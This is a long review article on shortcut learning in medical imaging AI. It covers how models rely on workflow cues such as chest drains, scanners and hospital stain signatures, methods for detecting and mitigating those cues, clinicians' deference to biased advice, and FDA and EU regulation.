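The benchmark recommends combining distance correlation with rebalancing, which worked well on both datasets and took little time. But on the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well. The combination helped more on the retinal scans, where its AUC was 0.08 higher than with rebalancing alone and varied much less between training runs. Mutual information also worked well but was slow. On a third dataset, of handwritten digits, it took 501 minutes, compared with one minute for ordinary training.

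The benefit depended on how strongly the marker predicted the class in the training data. For the digits, no method helped much until at least 85% of the images with the marker belonged to the class it was linked to. For the retinal scans, clear gains began at about 90%, and at 98% the best methods raised the AUC by 0.4 to 0.5. On the chest X-rays, several methods already helped between 70% and 85%, but the gains from adversarial unlearning without rebalancing shrank above 90%.

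Real markers cover much of this range. In a training set where half the patients had a pneumothorax, roughly 70% of patients with drains would have a pneumothorax at the Stanford collection's drain rates, and about 85% at the rates in Rueckel's Munich test images. In the COVID-19 collections with separate sources, the match between source and diagnosis was at or near 100%. The benchmark therefore suggests that these methods may do little for a moderately informative marker such as a drain. However, its markers were sex, pen thickness and an artificial filter, and a drain might behave differently.

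### Beer, beans and the next cue

The results for rebalancing, unlearning and separation all concern markers that the researchers had chosen in advance, and removing only those may not be enough. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling showed that networks trained on knee X-rays from a large American study of osteoarthritis could predict with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, although nothing about a knee joint shows what someone eats or drinks (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*).

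The team found that such networks often rely on differences in X-ray equipment and on markers of the clinic. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Patients' diets probably vary between clinics, so a network that recognises the clinic can predict diet better than chance. Some of the accuracy may also have come from patients' age, sex and weight, which affect both knees and drinking habits.

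The researchers had only marginal success removing these cues. Hill says that when one cue is blocked, a network "will instead learn another it previously ignored". The 2026 benchmark cites a similar warning from the team that audited the COVID-19 networks. A developer who removes the side markers from X-rays therefore needs to test the retrained network again, because it may now use the scanner's image style. Predicting something absurd from the same images is a useful check because it gives a rough idea of how much a network can learn from everything except the disease.

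### Remove the marker or declare it

Most of this work assumes that a model would be better without the marker. A marker may be missing or mean something different where the model is used, and the clinician usually knows about it already. Others argue that workflow contains information about risk, so a model should receive it openly as a separate input. Agniel's study of blood tests supports this, because the timing of an order often predicted survival better than the test result did. Caruana likewise advised keeping the asthma variable in a model that people can inspect and edit.

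Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, object to removal for a different reason. They argue that forcing a network to ignore a marker also discards useful information correlated with it. They instead leave the network unchanged and adjust its output according to whether the patient has a drain.

Suppose that 75% of training patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without. A model gives one patient with a drain a probability of 60% and one without a drain 40%. The first figure is low for a patient with a drain, and the second is high for a patient without one. To put both on a common scale where half of each group has the disease, one divides the odds by 3 for the patient with the drain and multiplies them by 3 for the other:

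with a drain: odds 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5, a probability of 33%
without a drain: odds 0.67 × 3 = 2, a probability of 67%

Kina and Petersen adjusted a network trained on Stanford X-rays to reduce the influence of chest drains on its scores for pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Before the adjustment, its AUC was 0.995 when every pneumothorax case in the test had a drain and no healthy patient did, and 0.226 when only the healthy patients had drains. After the adjustment, the AUC was 0.73 in both tests. This suggests that the network had learned something about collapsed lungs as well as drains, but each AUC comes from only about 50 images.

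The adjustment does not change the order of patients within either group. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, it would raise every patient's predicted probability and so detect more cases at a fixed threshold, but it would not make the model any better at distinguishing patients who have a collapsed lung from those who do not. It also requires staff or another program to record whether each patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen use that information to cancel the effect of the drain, whereas other advocates of declaring workflow information want it to contribute to the prediction.

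The right approach depends on the clinical task. A model meant to find disease that nobody has suspected or treated should not use the marker. This applies to an alarm for untreated pneumothorax, where there will be no drain, and to an app that checks moles at home, where there will be no ruler. It also applies to research that looks for new signs of disease in images, where researchers could easily mistake a workflow cue for a discovery.

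A model that forecasts what will happen under existing care, such as how many patients will die or need an intensive care bed, should use workflow information, for the same reason that Caruana's insurer should keep the asthma rule. The hospital should supply this information from its records rather than leave the network to infer it from pixels, so that staff can see it and notice when ordering habits change.

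A priority flag is a good reason to move a patient up a queue of unread X-rays, but a drain is not. A model that treats both as signs of disease will put treated patients ahead of some who still need a diagnosis. A hospital could instead combine a pneumothorax score that does not depend on drains with the recorded priority of the order.

A radiologist who uses a model as a second opinion also needs a score that does not depend on the marker, because the radiologist will combine that score with the information in the request. Declaring the marker as a separate input does not help if the image score still contains traces of it. A single model trained on both the image and the marker can learn how they overlap, as Badgeley's joint model did, but a radiologist who sees only the final score cannot subtract the part that was already known.

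## Testing what newer models rely on, 2022 to 2026

A radiologist can't tell from a model's score alone whether a marker influenced it. Researchers often begin with the easier question of whether the network holds any information about the marker. They freeze the trained network and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the marker from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the marker, but it relies on the marker only if the marker also changes its predictions.

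Suppose a network reduces each chest X-ray to two numbers. The first, a, rises with signs of fluid around the lungs. The second, b, is 1 for a portable scan and 0 for any other. A probe can identify portable scans perfectly from b, whether or not the network uses b to score fluid. If the score is 2a, b has no effect on it, but if the score is 2a + b, every portable scan gets an extra point, whatever the lungs look like.

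Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, found much the same in real networks. They trained one network to detect fluid on 10,000 Stanford X-rays, chosen so that all but 50 showed either a woman with fluid or a man without. They trained another on a balanced set. A probe could identify the patient's sex about equally well from either network (AUCs of 0.924 and 0.909). But the first network did much worse on the patients who broke the pattern, so only its predictions depended heavily on sex.

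The most direct way to show that a model relies on a cue is to change the cue, keep the disease the same and see whether the prediction changes. The Heidelberg group did this with ink on moles, and the team that audited COVID-19 networks did it by swapping the text on X-rays. Those cues were easy to add or move, but newer tests are designed for cues that can't be added by hand.

### Editing the X-ray

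*RoentMod*, the program that adds signs of disease to X-rays, can also expose shortcuts. Its developers took X-rays with no reported abnormality, added one disease at a time, and recorded how existing models' predictions for other diseases changed. Two of the four models they tested were foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many images and then adapted to particular tasks.

All four models changed their predictions for diseases the program had not been asked to add. One foundation model, ElixrB, raised its predictions of pneumonia or fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentile points. The other foundation model, Ark+, responded least overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 points. The models seem to have learned, in part, that sick patients tend to have several conditions at once.

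However, the editing sometimes changed more than the intended condition. Two radiologists examined 800 edited images and found that many showed an unrequested enlarged heart. It appeared in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show each of the other conditions. Some of the changed predictions may therefore have been correct. The experiment also added diseases rather than workflow markers. A similar test could add a chest drain to an image of a healthy chest, but researchers would first have to suspect that drains affect the model's predictions.

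### Comparing heatmaps and weights

Achara and colleagues developed a test called OSCAR, which compares three networks without editing images: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected cue. For each network, the researchers make heatmaps of the test images, divide the heatmaps into regions and rank the regions by importance. They calculate how closely the audited network's ranking agrees with the cue network's after accounting for the balanced network's ranking.

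When sex was the cue in the Stanford X-rays, this correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more patients who broke the pattern. This suggests that OSCAR measures something closer to reliance than a probe does. But two networks can use the same part of an image for different reasons, so the evidence is indirect.

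*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) examines a network's last layer, which multiplies each internal number by a weight and adds the results. The method trains a probe to detect the suspected cue and compares the probe's weights with the disease classifier's. If the two sets of weights are unrelated, the classifier presumably relies on information other than the cue.

The researchers first tried this on a network that identifies the fetal body part shown in an ultrasound image. A probe could identify the scanner with an AUC of 0.914, but its weights had little correlation with the classifier's. When the researchers selected training images so that most pictures of each body part came from one scanner, the correlation rose, as expected if the method detects shortcuts. They then examined a model that predicts premature birth. Its weights correlated moderately with the probe weights for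 cervical length, a recognised predictor, and only weakly with those for the scanner.

The paper goes too far in treating a low correlation as ruling out a shortcut. In the two-number example, suppose that portable scans also blur the base of the lungs, which raises a by 0.3. A probe can still recognise the scanner from b alone, and the classifier can use a alone, so their weights do not overlap. Yet the blur raises the classifier's score by 0.6 on every portable scan. Achara's team found a similar problem in practice. When they removed the direction associated with sex from their biased classifiers, performance did not change, although the classifiers had clearly relied on sex.

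### Taking the disease out of the picture

Unlike OSCAR and the weight comparison, hiding the disease doesn't require a label for the suspected cue. If a network still performs well with the disease hidden, something else in the image must be informative, as Bissoto's team showed with moles in 2019.

*Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection. A network trained on whole images had an AUC of 0.86 for fluid around the lungs when the researchers blacked out the lungs, and 0.47 when they showed it only the lungs.

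This result may be less damning than it looks, because fluid collects at the edge of the lung and can hide its lower border. An automatic outline of the lung may therefore leave the fluid outside, where the network can still use it. When the researchers kept a rectangle around the lungs instead of the exact outline, the AUC rose to 0.91, which fits this explanation.

Sourget and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second experiment, in which they trained and tested networks on images with the whole rectangle containing the lungs blacked out. The AUC was still at least 0.85 for fluid and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident looked at 35 diseased cases with the lungs hidden by either method and recognised disease in only two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. On ordinary images from the NIH collection, the networks trained with the lungs hidden had AUCs of only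 0.51 to 0.63, so most of what they had learned was probably specific to PadChest.

The size of the black rectangle may explain part of this result, as it did for moles. In the same study, slightly enlarging the visible area in only the diseased eye photographs raised the AUC to 1.0 for a network trained to detect glaucoma from the optic disc alone.

In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) used 13 popular cancer datasets, including skin photographs, breast ultrasound, lung CT and tissue slides. From each image they cut five 20-by-20-pixel squares, one from each corner and one from the centre, and trained four network designs on each set of squares. The networks reached up to 93% accuracy on squares of background.

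That figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from a set of skin images on which all four designs scored exactly 93.42% on all four corners. Sixteen separately trained networks would be very unlikely to make the same number of errors unless each gave every image the same answer. Always answering "benign" would get this score if 93.42% of the test images were benign.

The study's results for bowel tissue show this. One network had a sensitivity of 100%, while its accuracy and its precision, the share of flagged images that were truly positive, were both 81.36%. (The published column headings are in the wrong order, but only one matching of headings to numbers is consistent.) Those three values can occur together only if the network flagged every image. The researchers had balanced the classes for this experiment, but evidently not in the test data, so 50% was the wrong baseline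 for chance.

Some of the background squares from tissue images also contain tissue, whose colour may be a real sign of disease. In a balanced version of one of the larger skin datasets, accuracy on the background squares was about the same as guessing. Okonoda and colleagues may still be right that many of these datasets contain background cues, but their accuracy figures don't show this. The AUCs from Bissoto's and Sourget's experiments are better evidence, because a network that gives every image the same answer has an AUC of 0.50.

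Hiding the disease can show that an unknown cue exists, but not what it is. It also misses any cue in the same place as the disease, such as a chest drain or a hospital's image style. Researchers can examine such cues with editing, OSCAR and weight comparison, but only if they have already thought of them.

### Hospital signatures in tumour slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and scanned. In 2021 Frederick Howard and colleagues at the University of Chicago showed that slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection, carry a signature of the hospital that supplied them. Standardising the colours did not remove it. Patients also differ between hospitals, so a network could use the signature to predict survival or a mutation. Its accuracy looked better when the same hospitals supplied both training and test slides.

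Developers have since trained foundation models on far more slides. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested whether this solved the problem. The hospital was easier to predict from the models' internal numbers than the type of cancer was. This shows only that the models encode the hospital, but the researchers also found evidence that classifiers built on these models rely on it. The classifiers' errors came specifically from confusion with images of other cancer types from the same hospital.

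A larger benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes, such as types of tissue and cancer, from 34 medical centres. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) explains that the benchmark's robustness index is based on which images a model represents as most alike. A robust model places a slide near others of the same tissue from different hospitals, while a model that mainly reflects staining and scanners places it near different tissue from the same hospital. An index of 1 means that biology fully dominates.

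According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models in PathoROB scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on its index. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692, so more data seems to help, although the models also differed in other ways. Correcting both the slides' colours and the models' internal representations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals. Calculating the index requires a record of which hospital each slide came from.

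### When the suspicion arrives as text

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and responds in text, so it can answer questions about an X-ray or draft a report. The request can therefore reveal what a clinician suspects, even if the image contains no trace of that suspicion.

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models weigh text against images. The researchers used 1,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, half of them abnormal, and asked the models whether each was normal. With the patient's own text and image, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 18% when the researchers replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. When they replaced only the image, its answer still matched the original patient's diagnosis 82% of the time.

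A program that read only the text would behave almost identically, being right 83% of the time with the correct text and 17% with the opposite text. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly the same results as GPT-5, and telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

The paper is less clear about what kind of text had this effect, describing it in one place as the indication or history and elsewhere as the radiologist's report. A report would practically contain the answer, since the labels came from reports, and a sensible reader might well trust it. The experiment shows that text can override the image, but a referral to check for pneumonia might have a much weaker effect.

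Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept the text fixed and changed only the X-ray. They asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, and recorded which answers were correct. They then swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. An ideal model would keep all its correct answers in the first case and change all of them in the second.

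| Model | Answers changed, same finding | Answers changed, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it was reversed. The other four models used the image, but each kept about half of the answers it should have changed.

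Ordinary accuracy would not reveal this. A language model that received no images scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the models scored 50.0% to 73.0%.

One result suggests that the view of the X-ray matters, although the study was not designed to test this. When the researchers blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, Gemma-4 changed 72.1% of its correct answers on back-to-front images but only 21.0% on front-to-back images, the view typical of patients who cannot stand. Perhaps it relied more on other signs of illness in those patients, but the two groups also had different mixes of findings.

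Second, the difference between the table's two columns shrank when the researchers considered only replacement X-rays taken from the same view as the original. For the four models that used the image, it fell from between 22.7 and 41.8 percentage points to between 16.1 and 33.5. Some of the models' apparent sensitivity to disease may have been sensitivity to the view.

### Reports, devices and missing images

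These experiments used yes-or-no questions, and none measured how often a model that writes reports repeats the referral. The closest evidence on copying comes from *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026), which studied a system that looks up reports on similar X-rays and gives them to the model as background. When the retrieved reports were relevant, 95% of the new reports contained an eight-word phrase that was copied from them and did not appear in the radiologist's own report, compared with none of the reports written without retrieval.

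The system also tended to retrieve the wrong cases. For 24 of 28 normal X-rays, at least one of the retrieved reports described an abnormality. Idoko and colleagues explain that the search matched images mainly by anatomy and by how staff had taken them, and much less by disease. A portable X-ray of a healthy chest could therefore bring up reports on sick patients who also had portable X-rays, and the model might copy findings from those reports.

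Other models omit findings. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) tested systems that describe CT scans and found that some repeatedly produced the same long report of normal findings. Two models that took the image as direct input mentioned an average of 1.51 and 1.97 abnormal findings per report, while the scans had an average of 3.43.

A model can also write convincingly about an image it never received. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks, three of them biomedical, without the images. In every case, the models' accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy they gained when the images were added. This comparison somewhat understates the images' contribution, because some of the accuracy without them comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Still, a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model can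 read an X-ray.

The evidence that vision-language models rely on medical devices in the image is more limited. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) searched for the visual concepts that best explained how a model separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which included pacemaker wires and ECG leads. The paper interprets this as the model using signs that a doctor had suspected a problem. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes one case in which a model wrongly reported a collapsed lung and, when asked for its evidence, cited a chest drain. This is only an anecdote, and a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

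*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four models on NIH X-rays, and two of them failed to recognise any of the 432 cases of pneumothorax. Many pneumothorax patients in that collection had drains, so a model that used the shortcut of detecting drains would probably have done better.

### Whether scale and broader data have helped

Larger models and broader data have probably reduced reliance on some hospital signatures, but there is little evidence that they have reduced reliance on drains, portable scans or clinicians' written suspicions. The best evidence of improvement is the link between training data and robustness in PathoROB, though no model tested there was fully robust.

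The chest X-ray results are mixed. Ark+ responded less to irrelevant diseases than the other models in the RoentMod experiment, but a conventional network trained on several collections responded more strongly to them than a similar one trained only on NIH images. Large pretrained models have detected pneumothorax well in patients with a chest drain but failed to detect it in those without one.

The largest vision-language models were better than smaller ones at ignoring irrelevant history. When Restrepo and colleagues added five misleading older reports, most of them about other parts of the body, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84%, while the much smaller LLaVA 1.5's fell from 79% to 66%. But GPT-5 followed contradictory text about the current X-ray as readily as the small models did. Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and may behave differently.

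Broader training data may help only with cues that differ between hospitals. Hospitals stain slides differently, so adding more hospitals to the training data weakens the link between any one stain and a disease. But hospitals everywhere use drains, so adding more of them only supplies more examples of the link between a drain and a disease. None of these studies tested this explanation by training the same model on progressively broader data and measuring its reliance on a drain.

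Many developers skip even the simpler check of testing a model at another hospital. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images. They could confirm an independent external test in only 173 (24.5%).

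## What clinicians and regulators can check

A doctor who uses an imaging model usually sees a score, sometimes with a heatmap, and rarely has access to the model's internal numbers or to a set of edited test images. Suppose a doctor suspects a collapsed lung and orders an urgent portable X-ray, and the model reports a high risk. The model may have detected the collapse or only the portable scanner, and the score would fit the doctor's suspicion either way.

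A low score for a patient who walked to the X-ray department is just as ambiguous. It may reflect a normal-looking lung, or only the fact that staff did not request a portable X-ray.

### Clinicians given biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice when a model relies on something irrelevant. In the study, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was responsible. They read two cases without AI, three with scores from a standard model and three with scores from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians,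 chosen at random, also saw heatmaps when a score was above 50 out of 100.

The trial registration, reproduced by Syfrah, describes three biased models, and each participant saw one of them. One always gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over. Another gave a high heart failure score to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Of the three biases, the filter is most like a workflow marker because it resembles a scanner's image style.

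| Advice | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done nothing or recovered more than half of the loss. The accuracy figures also average over three diagnoses, only one of which had a biased score. If accuracy on the other two stayed at the baseline, accuracy on the biased one fell by about 34 points.

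Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Participants could see this evidence of bias, but most of the harm remained. The study was a survey with written cases, and the participants were not radiologists, so the size of the effect in practice may differ. Participants also had an advantage over a doctor misled by a workflow marker, because a biased score could conflict with their own impression of the case. When a marker reflects the doctor's own suspicion, the score will usually agree with that suspicion.

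Wrong AI suggestions can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

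Some of this is ordinary deference to advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had.

Errors that the doctor and the model share are harder to notice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which readers diagnosed cases with and without AI. The AI helped overall, with 477 of 5,264 assisted readings changing from wrong to right and 32 losing accuracy. The model was wrong in 120 readings, and the reader's final answer matched the wrong output in 93 of them. The reader had been right without the model in 12 of those 93 and had already been wrong in the other 81.

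A study that counted all 93 as blind trust in the model would overstate how often the model misled readers. But in those 81 readings the model also failed to correct the reader, who could easily have taken its answer as confirmation. The trial does not show whether the cases were hard for everyone or the model had learned pathologists' habits from its labels.

None of these experiments gave clinicians a model that reflected their own earlier decisions. But they suggest that a doctor would probably not recognise such a model from its output, since clinicians often miss more obvious errors.

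Better explanations might help a little. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In one experiment in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

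*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) concedes that explanations cannot reliably reveal a spurious cue, but argues that they can still help experts follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones. This is reasonable when a wrong output comes with a strange heatmap. It doesn't help much when the cue is a chest drain, because the drain lies beside the collapsed lung and a heatmap centred on it looks sensible. A scanner's image style covers the whole picture, so a heatmap has no single place to highlight.

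### A classifier for lesions already under suspicion

Moleanalyzer-pro, the skin classifier that the Heidelberg group tested with ink and scale bars, did far worse in two Australian clinics. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on 373 lesions from 325 people in Queensland. General practitioners who specialise in skin cancer examined each patient's whole body, picked out the lesions that might be melanoma, photographed them and then removed them for laboratory examination. They requested the classifier's score only after the consultation, so it could not influence which lesions they picked.

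| Classifier's output | Melanoma | Not melanoma | Share with melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 72 | 120 | 37.5% |
| Not suspicious | 42 | 139 | 23.2% |
| All lesions | 114 | 259 | 30.6% |

Sensitivity was 63.2% and specificity 53.7%. The AUC was 0.615 at one clinic and 0.602 at the other, compared with 0.969 for the unmarked lesions in the Heidelberg ink experiment. A "suspicious" result raised the probability of melanoma only from 30.6% to 37.5%, which would hardly change a doctor's mind. If the doctors had left every "not suspicious" lesion in place, they would have avoided removing 139 harmless ones but missed 42 melanomas, eight of them invasive.

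Prior suspicion could produce a result like this. In the invented example used earlier for verification bias, an examination flagged 80 of the 100 melanomas and 90 of the 900 harmless moles. A model that only reproduced the examination would have an AUC of 0.85 on all 1,000 moles. Among the 170 flagged moles, its AUC would be 0.50 because it would give all of them the same score. A model that had learned real signs of melanoma would also perform worse on the flagged moles, since the doctors had already excluded the obviously harmless ones.

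Miller and colleagues suggest instead that the classifier's training images may not suit Australian patients. They point out that the same device had a sensitivity of 81.6% to 97.1% in European and American studies. The melanomas were also at an early stage, with three quarters confined to the top layer of skin and none more than 1 mm deep. The manufacturer has published little about the training images, so outsiders cannot check how far they differ from images of Australian patients.

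The study cannot separate these causes. The clinics would also need to score lesions that the doctors had not suspected, then follow up to find any that were melanomas. The results do show that the classifier adds very little for an experienced doctor in these clinics who has already decided that a lesion looks worrying.

### What the rules ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell such products. Its main guidance on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers data management, validation and monitoring after sale. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). An earlier FDA agenda had put it on the second-tier list. Even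 the final version will only make recommendations, and manufacturers may use other approaches that satisfy the law.

The draft recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits "all relevant demographic groups" similarly, and gives race, ethnicity, sex and age as examples. Demographic groups don't cover workflow markers, such as whether a patient has a drain or was imaged on a portable scanner. The FDA could also ask for results broken down by these markers, which would use the same statistical methods. The harder part for manufacturers would be obtaining the records.

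The FDA's final guidance on updates lets a manufacturer submit a plan of future changes with its original application, then make those changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Manufacturers can therefore fix problems quickly, but a hospital's own test results may describe an older version of the product. For generative models, such as those that draft radiology reports, the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments in August, including on how to monitor them after sale.

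The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on the person using the product. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), the Act classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires human oversight, traceability and monitoring after sale. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to AI in regulated medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, so hospitals should confirm which date is in force.

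This kind of oversight is weak at catching the effects of workflow markers. A radiologist can overrule a score that looks wrong, but a score that repeats the referring doctor's suspicion will look right. The 2026 paper argues that hospitals must design the human role so that it stays active, and must maintain the expertise it depends on. Even with both measures in place, the radiologist could not tell that a particular score came from a drain. Somebody has to test the product on many patients to find that out.

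Two standards for research papers are also relevant, though neither is a law. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of what a study of a prediction model should report, including the source of the data, how the researchers determined the outcome, and the model's performance in important subgroups. Its examples of subgroups are sociodemographic. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge whether such a study is biased.

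The original PROBAST, from 2019, asked whether every predictor would be available when doctors used the model. That question can expose a workflow marker in written records, such as a treatment code entered after the diagnosis. It works less well for images. When the predictor is an X-ray, it will be available, so a reviewer may answer yes without considering that the study's X-rays showed drains and future ones will not.

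### When practice changes after deployment

A model that passes its tests can fail later because staff start to work differently. The model in the earlier example detects 98% of drained pneumothoraces and 50% of undrained ones, so its sensitivity is 88% when 80% of cases have drains. If the hospital then starts watching small pneumothoraces instead of draining them, and the share with drains falls to 40%, sensitivity drops to 69%, although neither the model nor the disease has changed. The number of alerts also falls, so a manager who tracks only alerts might conclude that fewer patients had a collapsed lung.

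Differences between individual staff members can matter as much as a change of policy. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. With only five patients, the range is very imprecise, but a change of staff could evidently alter a product's performance.

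The other failure begins when clinicians act on the model's output and their actions become labels. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes changed a mammogram's category after seeing the AI output. In some cases the output had drawn their attention to something they had missed, and in others they trusted it more than their own first judgement. The hospital record would show the same new category in both cases.

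An invented example shows how this can make a model look better than it is. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease. The model flags 70 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 90%. Radiologists working alone would have got every case right, but they now accept a third of the model's errors. As a result, their reports list 30 healthy patients as diseased and 10 diseased patients as healthy.

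| | Patients labelled diseased | Flagged | Patients labelled healthy | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True disease status | 100 | 70 (70%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| Labels from the new reports | 120 | 100 (83%) | 880 | 820 (93%) |

If a developer uses the new reports to monitor the model, it will appear to have improved when it hasn't. If the developer also trains the next version on those reports, that version will learn 40 of the old model's mistakes as correct answers.

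Models can also influence which patients get a reliable diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* found that AI assistance redirected the use of chest CT scans without reducing it. If CT settles the diagnosis, patients whom both the doctor and the model miss may never get a definitive label, and their absence will make the model look more sensitive. This is verification bias again, but here the model's output influences who gets the test.

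Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show that the measured benefit of AI assistance can depend heavily on the labels used to score it. They asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a model trained on labels from the same public repository. When scored against the repository's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then graded the X-rays independently and found 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant, so much of the apparent benefit had come from the uncertain X-rays. The panel's members often disagreed, so their grades are an alternative standard and not necessarily a better one.

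### An audit of one product

A hospital that wants to use a pneumothorax alert in its emergency department can check whether the alert relies on workflow markers by using the product's scores and the hospital's own records, without access to the neural network or its training images.

| Step | Data the hospital needs |
|---|---|
| List the decisions made before the image | Request text and priority, department, scanner, view, times of order and image, earlier images and treatments |
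| Test patients on whom nobody has acted | Times of drain insertion and removal, first X-ray of each episode, later CT scans, independent readings |
| Match on workflow | The same workflow records for patients with and without pneumothorax |
| Compare with a workflow-only baseline | Records made before the X-ray, for separate groups of patients to fit and test the baseline |
| Repeat after a change in practice | Product version, threshold and score for each X-ray, doctors' first and final readings, a dated log of changes |

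The auditor can best list the decisions by following a patient's route with the people who do the work. A radiographer will know that one room takes mostly trauma patients, which the database may not record. Published cases give a starting point, and Achara and colleagues mention hospital site, scanner manufacturer, skin markings, drains and side markers. For each item, the auditor should count how often it occurs in patients with and without pneumothorax.

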